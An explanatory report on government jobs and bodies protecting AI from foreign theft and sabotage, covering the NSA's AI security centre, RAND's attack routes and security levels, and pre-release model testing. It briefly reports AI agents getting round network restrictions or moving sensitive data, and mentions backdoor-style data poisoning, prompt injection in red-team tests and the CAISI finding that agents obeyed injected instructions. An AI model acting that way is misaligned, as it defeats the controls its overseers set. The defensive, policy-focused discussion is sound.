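# Government security and intelligence jobs that protect AI

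## What is being protected, and from whom?

Government jobs that protect AI are posts in security agencies, intelligence services and a few technical institutes. The people in them try to stop foreign states from stealing, sabotaging or infiltrating advanced AI systems. Most of those systems belong to AI developers, or labs, which are private companies that train advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Officials who work on a lab's security mostly advise it, because they don't own or run its systems. In September 2023, General Paul Nakasone, then director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), announced an AI Security Center (AISC) dedicated to this work. The NSA collects signals intelligence and secures national security systems. An NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, the Associated Press reported in *NSA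 starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023).

### Using AI, defending against it, protecting it

Government staff deal with AI in several ways that are easily confused. Some use it, like an analyst who has a model summarise intercepted messages. Others defend the public against people who attack with it, for example by helping hospitals fix weaknesses in their networks before criminals use AI to find them. A smaller number protect AI itself. They might warn a developer that a foreign service is trying to steal its newest model, or show it how such a service could break in. One sentence of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register (2026) published three days later, covers all of this by committing the government to hardening information systems, protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and building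 up the country's AI-enabled capabilities. This report is about protecting AI itself, and it discusses the other two kinds of work only where the staff who protect AI also do them.

In a national security memorandum of June 2026, Trump told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, among others, to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies so that security agencies would get new models sooner. He also told the defense secretary and the NSA director to work with companies on ways to stop foreign adversaries from stealing, copying or compromising those models, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). An official who offers to help a developer with security may therefore come from an agency that also wants the developer's models.

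### What a foreign state could take or break

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A state's hackers might steal them from a badly guarded copy that a team made for an experiment. They would then avoid the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of running the finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent for a finished model to process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those prices are for older models, but the imbalance makes weights worth stealing. The thief also escapes any restrictions and monitoring the developer applies to its customers.

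A state can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, it sends the model huge numbers of questions through the ordinary customer interface and trains its own model on the answers. In April 2026, the White House accused China of doing this.

Training methods and code are harder to secure than weights because they sit on many laptops and in many shared documents. A thief might need to compromise only one laptop to get them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the study of weights, reports that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method can therefore substitute for chips, which matters most to a country that cannot get enough of them.

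Developers get most of their training data from the public web and commercial suppliers, so they never fully control it. A state that broke into a supplier could copy data that a developer had paid for. It could also slip in examples that train the model to behave badly, giving the state hidden influence over a system its rivals will use.

Intelligence agents could also attack AI systems physically, through chips and data centres. They could tamper with equipment on its way to the site, or pick up the electrical signals that leak from running machines. This might let them obtain the weights while the model is running or, in a crisis, switch off a rival's models. Government Executive notes that data centres have become more attractive targets in times of international tension.

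An intelligence service can learn what a lab's staff know without stealing any files. It can bribe or threaten a researcher, get its own candidate hired, or listen to people discuss their work at a conference. It would learn which ideas worked and, perhaps as usefully, which ones the lab spent a year on and dropped. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes like these highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest.

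Security specialists sort the possible harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when an outsider copies a model's weights. Integrity fails when someone alters a model or its data, for instance so that a coding assistant writes a hidden flaw into software whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Availability fails when, for example, an attack on a data centre's power supply takes down a model that an army relies on. The AISC uses the same three terms. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page, which carries the centre's new name, also describes the aim more plainly as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing".

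The threat can also be domestic. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that nobody can switch off, weaken or change an AI system that US forces rely on unless they get approval first. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum says the rule covers every entity, "commercial or otherwise", so it applies to the system's developer as much as to a spy. The rule protects the system's integrity and availability.

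### RAND's attack routes and security levels

Most public analysis is about confidentiality, and the 2024 RAND study set its terms. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them six government specialists in information security and eight senior security staff from leading AI companies. From the interviews and from published cases they compiled 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
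- stealing or guessing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- going round that system, for example through a forgotten copy of the weights
- attacks peculiar to AI, distillation among them
- eavesdropping, and reaching networks that have no internet connection
- physical entry, from a planted device to a military takeover
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, meaning bribes, extortion and planted job candidates

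Some of the equipment for these attacks is cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 for its feasibility to each of five classes of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with only basic protection. They rated eight routes as probably infeasible for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against these routes, and strong defences elsewhere do not help, since good software security, for example, does not stop an attacker from bribing an engineer.

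Each of the five security levels answers to one class of attacker, and each takes in every measure from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, a reputable cloud provider, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
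| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider threat programme, software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

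From SL4 up, a developer can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points and has to build the protection into special equipment. This equipment can, for example, limit output speed. Weights run to terabytes, and a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to leave over a link that carries one megabyte a second, which gives defenders time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about this measure. Some thought it incredibly useful, while others thought it would fail and would cripple legitimate use.

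In 2024, the researchers wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough to keep out every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Where developers stand now

Public evidence on this is thin. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme from weights to training methods and know-how, with 44 attack routes and five parallel levels. They thought most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, but this is an informed guess rather than a measurement. The third level includes an insider threat programme and formal classification of secrets. They said developers could probably start on it today and still look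 like ordinary companies, which suggests that not all of them had got that far.

At levels 4 and 5, researchers would work in shielded rooms, know only their own part of the project, and accept limits on their travel and on whom they talk to. Protecting know-how would restrict staff more than protecting weights, because a developer can lock up weights but not conversations. The study leaves each company to decide whether any of these measures are worthwhile. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and stay at level 2 on its methods.

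### Do the highest levels need government?

The case for government involvement rests on things a company cannot buy, the most obvious being secret intelligence about attackers. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer that bases its defences on published incidents is therefore preparing for the attackers who got caught, whereas an agency that intercepts foreign communications may learn of an operation before it begins.

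Governments can also vet candidates more thoroughly than companies can. An employer can check references and a criminal record, but it cannot search intelligence files for a candidate's contacts with a foreign service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting among the measures for their top two levels. A company that catches a spy on its staff can dismiss and sue them, but only the state can arrest them, search their home and put them in prison. Spies have little reason to stop if they risk nothing worse than losing their jobs.

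There is also an economic argument. The developer pays for security, but much of the harm falls on other people if a dangerous model gets out, so the developer will tend to spend too little on security. This seems right, but it supports standards and inspections more than putting intelligence officers in touch with labs.

However, most of the measures on RAND's lists are engineering and management, which companies can buy or build. The first two levels consist largely of commercial products and good habits. Much of SL4 is specialised hardware, and RAND deliberately left out of SL5 anything that needed novel research, so a rich developer could in principle commission the work. It can also hire people who used to work for intelligence agencies. The agencies are not obviously better at keeping secrets, since RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered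 severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies. If the experts who thought SL3 sufficient are right, there is little need for government help.

The disagreement is over whether a leading state will treat a developer's weights as a top-priority target. If it will not, a company can pay for most of the security it needs. If it will, the company still has to build nearly all of that security itself, and it needs the government only for warnings, background checks and arrests. None of these requires officials to run a lab's security, and the US government has not asked to. The June memorandum offers security partnerships to what the White House calls "willing" companies.

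### Which bodies do the work, and under what names

American bodies go by two sets of names because Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 that makes federal agencies write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order applies to letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. The order defines the new term using US law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, so the renaming gave no agency a new power or subject. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. An NSA notice about "SI security" is about the models people use now, although "superintelligence" in the industry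 usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's.

The AISC thus became the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both new names appear in the NSA's (2026) announcement of joint guidance on what to do when an AI agent being tested takes harmful actions its user never intended. But Giella found "SI" and "AI" side by side on pages of the State and Energy Departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

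The NSA is also reorganising. In September, Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that one of the five would be for AI, and that it was unclear what would happen to the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AISC.

| Body | Department | What it may do to or for a company | A typical job |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC | NSA, in the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) | Advise | Cybersecurity analyst |
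| CAISI | US Commerce Department | Test models, by agreement; advise | Research scientist who evaluates models |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | US Department of Homeland Security | Advise; help after an attack, on request | Cybersecurity adviser |
| FBI | US Justice Department | Investigate and arrest; warn | Counterintelligence agent |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | None; its head reports to the president | Advise and warn | Counterintelligence analyst |
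| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, under the Foreign Secretary | Advise; help after an attack | Security researcher |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Test models, by agreement | Research scientist or engineer |
| MI5, Britain's domestic security service | Under the Home Secretary | Investigate, leaving arrests to the police; advise | Investigator or protective security adviser |

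## What does the NSA's AI security centre do for developers?

The AISC's visible work for AI developers has mostly been publishing advice. In June 2026, President Trump told it to offer them much more, including intelligence about attackers and help with vetting staff. There is no public account of how much of that help any company has received.

### How the centre began

The AISC came out of a study of how the NSA would use AI in future, which found a "clear need" to work on AI security, according to Matishak in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. When General Nakasone announced the centre in September 2023, he argued that the NSA had a particular responsibility because it oversees the security of national security systems, the government networks that carry classified information and military commands. The agency also had close ties to the defense industrial base, the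 companies that supply the US military. Nakasone said the centre would help industry "understand the threats against their intellectual property". He did not say who would lead it or how large it might grow.

The NSA put its AI security centre inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which it had opened in 2020 to exchange information with companies. The Collaboration Center began with one industry partner and had more than 1,300 four years later, according to the NSA's annual cybersecurity review (2024). The agency hoped to repeat that success with AI.

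The AISC mainly serves people who use AI for defence and intelligence, however, and developers are involved as their suppliers. Its official mission, still stated on its web page, is to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. But protecting developers' secrets has been part of the job from the start. According to Clark's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, said in September 2024 that the centre could be most useful in protecting intellectual property and in making sure that people use models properly.

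The AISC's staff also spend time on other projects. They work with CAISI on evaluating models, and they lend expertise to an NSA and Cyber Command study of how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. Both are described in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places experts in federal offices.

### What Congress has required

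For its first year, the AISC existed at the discretion of the NSA's director. Congress gave it a basis in statute in December 2024, through section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, which lists the centre's functions. A year later, in section 6601 of the annual defence act, Congress added the duty to develop guidance on defending AI from theft by foreign states.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), held in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and bills, requires the NSA's director to identify the weaknesses of advanced AI, especially those that ordinary computer systems do not share. The director must also identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would most help a foreign state that gained access to them, and set out ways to detect attacks, respond to them and recover.

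The director is allowed, but not required, to work with companies, researchers and other agencies, and to provide computing resources for this. He must publish the guidance, but Congress set no deadline, and he decides who should receive it and may issue it at a classified level. The NSA could therefore meet its duty by giving a handful of companies a classified paper that the public might never learn about.

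Members of Congress introduced a more demanding bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, in June 2025. It would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" through the AISC. The bill had not passed when AGORA archived its copy, *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), in January 2026.

| | Section 6601 (law) | Playbook bill |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Foreign states | Foreign states and other well-resourced attackers |
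| Deadline | None | Progress report after 90 days, final report after 270 |
| Report to Congress | Not required | Required, to both intelligence committees |
| Public version | Optional | Required |
| Contact with developers | Optional | Required |
| Government's own role in securing AI | Not mentioned | Analysis required |

If the bill had become law on the same day as section 6601, 18 December 2025, the final report would have been due in mid-September 2026. To write it, NSA staff would have had to read developers' risk and security policies, interview experts, hold round tables and visit the places where companies build AI. They would also have had to work with a federally funded research centre that had already studied how to protect models from states, a description that fits RAND.

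The sponsors also wanted the NSA to identify any level of security that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing AI. The NSA would then have described a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment, including how it would vet staff and plan for emergencies. The sponsors added that none of this authorised any regulation. Even a partly secret analysis would have given developers something to test their own plans against, but section 6601 does not call for one.

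The looser duty can be defended, because public guidance can show attackers which weaknesses the defenders know about, and a deadline might have produced a superficial document. But classified guidance only reaches people with security clearances, which many of the engineers who would have to act on it presumably lack. As of early December 2026, almost a year after Congress ordered the guidance, the NSA does not appear to have published any under section 6601.

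### The help on offer since June 2026

In section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump gave the defense secretary, the energy secretary, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to set up security partnerships with willing companies through the AISC. The officials had to set up these partnerships, but each form of help was optional and depended on available funds. Companies gained no legal right to the help.

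The memorandum lists six forms of help but gives no procedures for them. Ordinary security practice and the NSA's dealings with defence suppliers suggest how each would work.

Sharing threat intelligence means telling a company what the government knows about the people attacking it. Suppose an NSA analyst learns from intercepted messages that a foreign group has set up a server to attack an AI lab. The analyst would remove anything that could reveal the source and give the lab the server's address. The lab's security team would search its records for contact with that address and tell the analyst what it found. Those findings might help the NSA find the group's other targets.

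Some threat intelligence is public, such as the advisory on distillation that the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published in September. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models. They said the companies hide this by sending requests through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", sharing premium subscriptions among whole teams, and switching routes automatically when a developer blocks one. The agencies also told developers what to look for, such as a new account that runs at its maximum from the start.

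The agencies recommended that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is worth less. A developer that misjudged an honest customer would then be selling them worse answers without telling them. The agencies also want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see, because distillers spread out their requests so that no single company notices the pattern. An agency might help with this, since competitors have reasons not to show each other their customer records.

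In a joint red-team exercise, government and company staff would attack the company's systems with its permission. They would first agree which systems they could attack and when to stop. NSA staff could copy the methods of a particular foreign intelligence service and try to get from an ordinary employee's laptop to the servers that hold the model's weights. Afterwards the company would know which alarms had failed. The team could also attack the model itself, for instance by hiding instructions in a document to see whether an AI agent follows them and leaks data. Private security firms can do much of this, so the NSA would mainly be adding its knowledge of how particular states operate.

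Help with personnel vetting would let a developer ask about a candidate before giving them access to its secrets. The developer would send the person's details, presumably with their consent, and officials would check them against files that employers can't see. The memorandum doesn't specify what the developer would get back. A full explanation might expose a source, but a warning without reasons would be hard to act on, because the company couldn't explain its decision to the candidate or judge whether the officials had made a mistake.

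The fourth form is joint research on security that "the private sector cannot undertake alone". A developer could commission the special hardware that RAND's higher security levels require, but could not test it against attack methods that only intelligence agencies know. The NSA could run that test and report whether the hardware withstood the attacks, perhaps without revealing the methods.

At data centres, officials could inspect the guards, power supply and networks, and check for leaking signals and equipment that has been tampered with. The Energy Department has relevant experience, as its laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and, Horizon notes, were the first to host advanced commercial models in classified settings.

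The last form is technical support of the kind the NSA already gives the defense industrial base, which makes it the easiest to picture.

Section 3(b) of the memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the rule that no company may switch off or weaken AI the military depends on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* treats the security partnerships and lucrative contracts as incentives, and the contract terms as the penalty. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for certain reasons, including sharing threat intelligence.

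A developer in a dispute with the Defense Department might therefore keep some of its ties to the NSA, as Anthropic has. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Yet by August 2026 the NSA was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model on an experimental basis, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

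### The free services for defence suppliers

Any company qualifies for the NSA's free security services if it has a contract or subcontract with the Defense Department, or access to the department's non-public information. It sends an email, the NSA confirms that it qualifies, and it signs a simple form. The department pays, because much of the information at risk is its own. A company can choose any of four services, which the NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* page describes:

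- Protective DNS checks every internet address that a company's computers look up and blocks the malicious ones. It uses commercial lists and a private one from the NSA.
- In attack surface management, NSA staff look at the company from outside, as an attacker would. They find every system that faces the internet and send the company a list of problems in order of urgency.
- Threat intelligence collaboration gives the company's analysts a secure channel to the NSA's, who share information that is not public and answer questions.
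- Autonomous penetration testing is an AI tool that tries to break into the company's internal network. It can play an outsider or a malicious employee, and it repeats the attack after the company has fixed a weakness.

By the end of fiscal 2024, 1,000 companies had enrolled in the services. That is less than 1 per cent of the more than 100,000 companies in the defense industrial base, although the NSA concentrates on small businesses that support critical programmes. In a May 2024 article, the NSA (2024) quoted the founder of one such business, with between 8 and 32 workers, who said the address filter took 15 minutes to set up. The filter was handling 70 million lookups a day at the time.

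The NSA's own figures look good, but they mostly count activity. In a small trial of the penetration-testing tool, companies found more than 25,000 weaknesses in their internal networks and quickly fixed thousands of the serious ones. For just over 20 companies that supply US forces in Europe, the programme blocked 3.4 million threats, 3.2 million of them using information from the NSA. This suggests that the agency knows of many threats that commercial lists miss, unless its list overlaps with theirs. These figures don't show how many break-ins the services prevented, since a single infected laptop can try the same blocked address thousands of times.

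One case from the same review is more persuasive, because the NSA gave companies information they lacked while they still had time to use it. The NSA was helping more than 50 companies that carry cargo and people for the US military when it noticed that several were running software with known flaws. Attackers were already trying to exploit those flaws, which could have let them run their own programs on the companies' networks. The NSA warned the companies, which installed the fixes within hours and confirmed that nobody had got in.

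The NSA also gains from the arrangement, because it receives data on the addresses that companies look up and searches it for signs of foreign attacks. An AI developer may be more reluctant than a small manufacturer to share this data, since it could reveal which suppliers and research sites the developer's staff use. Some developers also have wider reasons to distrust the NSA. Companies don't have to report incidents to the Collaboration Center, though their defence contracts may oblige them to report elsewhere.

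The programme also suits a small manufacturer better than a leading AI developer because the NSA built it for companies with little security expertise. A company like Google already filters addresses and tests its own networks, but it cannot buy the NSA's private intelligence. A start-up with valuable training methods and two security engineers might benefit from all four services.

Section 4(c) probably matters most to developers without defence work, because those with a defence contract already qualify. The legal basis the NSA would use to exchange information with developers without such contracts is less clear. The agency says the Collaboration Center's power to share information with companies comes from a provision of the 2019 defence act and a 2020 delegation of authority, and the delegation concerns the defense industrial base. The Collaboration Center has already moved some way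 up the AI supply chain by starting to give analytic support to semiconductor manufacturers in fiscal 2024.

### What has reached developers?

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. Neither the White House nor the NSA appears to have named a partner under section 4(c) or described any help that a partner received. This is weak evidence that nothing happened, because a developer might not want foreign customers to know that it works with an intelligence agency, and the NSA would not want attackers to know which networks it is watching.

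The NSA has certainly been in contact with AI developers. In August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke of "a lot of conversations" in the industry, especially among companies with the most advanced models. But he was discussing the NSA's wish for access to models, and as Defense One noted, he did not name the companies. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported months of private talks with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about advances in mathematics that might help to break encryption. It mentioned in passing that the labs still handle their own security.

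The AISC led its first publication in April 2024, working with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The paper was about how to install and run an AI system built by someone else, and was intended mainly for defence companies and the owners of national security systems. Developers could learn from it what government customers would expect, but the advice was for those customers.

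On 22 May 2025, according to the NSA's list of its AI guidance, the AISC released joint advice on securing the data used to train and operate AI. HSToday's *NSA’s AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* explains that the agencies treat data as part of the AI supply chain and cover its use in development, testing and operation. This advice is closer to developers' own problems, such as someone tampering with their training data.

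The NSA issued guidance on the AI supply chain again in March 2026, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. This time it covered six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. The guidance is for organisations that develop, deploy or buy AI, and it suggests that they use it to question their vendors, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. Section 6601 also requires the director to examine the supply chain. Buyers want to know which components could harm them, but Congress also asked which ones would help a foreign state build better AI.

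The agency has also issued advice jointly with others, sometimes under their lead. In December 2025, the advice covered using AI in the computers that control physical machinery. In April 2026, the agency joined Australia's cybersecurity agency and others in issuing a guide to adopting AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own (NSA, 2026).

The guidance of 20 October 2026 on agents' unintended actions is for people who train and test models. In it, the AISC, CAISI, CISA and others set out ten practices for incidents such as an agent getting round a restriction on network access or moving sensitive data to another system. The NSA (2026) tells organisations to plan for such incidents, learn to recognise and contain them, and report them afterwards. The guidance mainly covers danger from the model itself, whereas section 6601 covers people who want to steal the model.

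Of these publications, only the September advisory on distillation is mainly about theft from developers. It is also the most specific, because it names the companies responsible and describes their methods. The agencies almost certainly needed intelligence or the developers' own records to write it. It is a better sign than the general advice of what a partnership could offer.

### Who does the work

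The AISC has advertised for mathematicians with experience in AI security and agents. According to the NSA's notice, the centre combines research with intelligence to find weaknesses in AI, suggest remedies and publish good practice. Recruits would work out how to approach technical problems, write algorithms and software to study them, and report their findings. They might also train colleagues.

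Applicants need a degree in mathematics, computer science or a related field, with at least 24 semester hours of advanced mathematics. Senior posts also require two years of relevant experience with a doctorate, or six with only a bachelor's degree. The NSA wants people who know linear algebra and probability and can design and test algorithms. It prefers experience in applying machine learning, but does not ask for experience at an AI company or in training large models. New staff may therefore understand the mathematics of an attack better than the daily work of an AI lab. The notice lists a salary of $132,751 to $197,200. NSA's *ARM* (2025), a similar notice from August 2025, places the job at the agency's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland.

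Other jobs at Fort Meade involve attacking models more directly. The recruitment site ClearanceJobs advertises for a *Senior AI/ML Security Engineer* to test language models and other machine learning systems for weaknesses. The engineer would run red-team assessments, analyse how the models behave and work out what the risks mean for operations. The job combines machine learning, cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, and requires a top-secret clearance and a polygraph (lie-detector) test. The advertisement does not name the employer, so the job may be with a contractor or another part of the NSA.

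## Who examines unreleased models for the US government?

Two American bodies examine AI models before their developers release them: the NSA, which does this largely in secret, and CAISI, a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. Their testers can use models that hardly anyone outside the developer has seen, so a spy who fails to get into the lab might target the testers instead. Their results also help show how closely a developer should guard a model. If a model can break into a bank's network on its own, anyone who copies its weights gets a tool for such attacks as well as a commercial product.

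How the testers reach a model determines what they have to protect. Defense One points out that an agency with "access" might use the model through a service the company controls, or run a version inside a government network. With the company's service, the weights stay with the developer, and the government has to protect only passwords and test results. But the company could see the questions, which may draw on secret knowledge of foreign networks. Running the model on a government network keeps the questions secret but creates another copy of the weights that someone could steal.

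Testers learn little about what the model could do when it refuses a dangerous request, so they usually also want a version that doesn't refuse, and a thief would prefer that version too.

### What the order of 2 June set up

The testing scheme comes from Executive Order 14409. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May 2026, but the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the draft would make American companies less competitive, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials wanted 14, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30. In the order's opening section, Trump says America leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation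 with overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The scheme starts with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop it, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models meet that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The signed order also involves the commerce secretary, whom the May draft left out.

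The threshold is based on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet it unless the model was also good at attacking computers. The public can't see the details that determine whether skill at the mathematics of code-breaking counts.

The law firm Ropes & Gray calls it a significant choice to give these decisions to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian one. Developers may not know in advance whether a model will pass the threshold, and they get no chance to comment on the criteria, as they usually would with a federal standard. Foreign developers might also get into trouble at home for submitting a model to an American spy agency. But there are good reasons for secrecy. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign state could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. The order allows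 agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework within the same 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is likely to qualify. The developer can also give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. For example, a power company might use the model to find flaws in its own software before criminals have a comparable model. The partners' early access comes after the government's, so the public could wait considerably longer than a month.

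Government access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The insider-risk condition covers the risk that a government tester could be bribed or coerced, just as a lab's employee could. An agency might meet it by letting only a few named people use the model and recording everything they ask. Without the condition on use, the NSA might keep a model for its own operations after testing it. But the order leaves the terms to later negotiation, and Ropes & Gray advises developers to study them before agreeing.

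Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot use the scheme to forbid a release. But they keep their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one within weeks. In June it issued an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, according to Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, a Ukrainian article based on American reports. The department lifted the ban by the end of the month, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute.

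The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws and widens the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

### Which parts were working by December 2026?

Officials have said little about the scheme since the deadline passed.

| Part of the scheme | Deadline | Public evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmark and threshold | 1 August | The NSA was working on it in August; no announcement that it was ready |
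| Decisions on covered frontier models | None | No model named |
| Framework for early access | 1 August | The White House told developers in August what it would cover; later reports of the NSA examining unreleased models |
| Choice of trusted partners | None | No list of partners |

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to models, but he didn't say whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. Defense One concluded that the scheme might not yet be fully operational.

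By December there were stronger signs of activity. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He didn't name the models or explain what authority officials had relied on. A developer can agree to hold a model back, so these interventions didn't necessarily break the order's ban on licensing, although VandeHei likened them to secret regulation. The government probably had some form of early access by the end of the year, but it is unclear whether that access followed the order's procedure, with a benchmark, a formal decision by the director and a 30-day limit.

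The White House told major developers in August that the scheme does not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to prevent theft, since nobody needs to steal a published model, but less sense if the aim is to find dangerous hacking abilities early, because a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it.

### CAISI and its troubles

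CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it voluntarily, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and gave it more work on national security. It still cannot require a developer to hand over a model.

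CAISI develops methods for testing models and assesses the risks they pose to cybersecurity. It also tests foreign models so the government can see how far behind American ones they are and whether they are safe to use. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that AI agents built on these models were much more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into the material they were working with.

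CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre can do useful work on this budget if developers supply the models and the computing power, but it would then depend on the companies it tests.

It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, and dismissed him within days. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, and sources told the Washington Post that officials had pushed him out because of it, Сизов writes. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had been acting head of the department's advanced research agency. Fall resigned in July after three months, with no public explanation. This left the centre without a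 permanent head, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. It still had none in November, when the head of NIST was also acting as its director.

CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. CAISI may still be testing models, since it can report to developers and officials in private. But outsiders can no longer check its methods, or see whether it found a problem that a developer then ignored.

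In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

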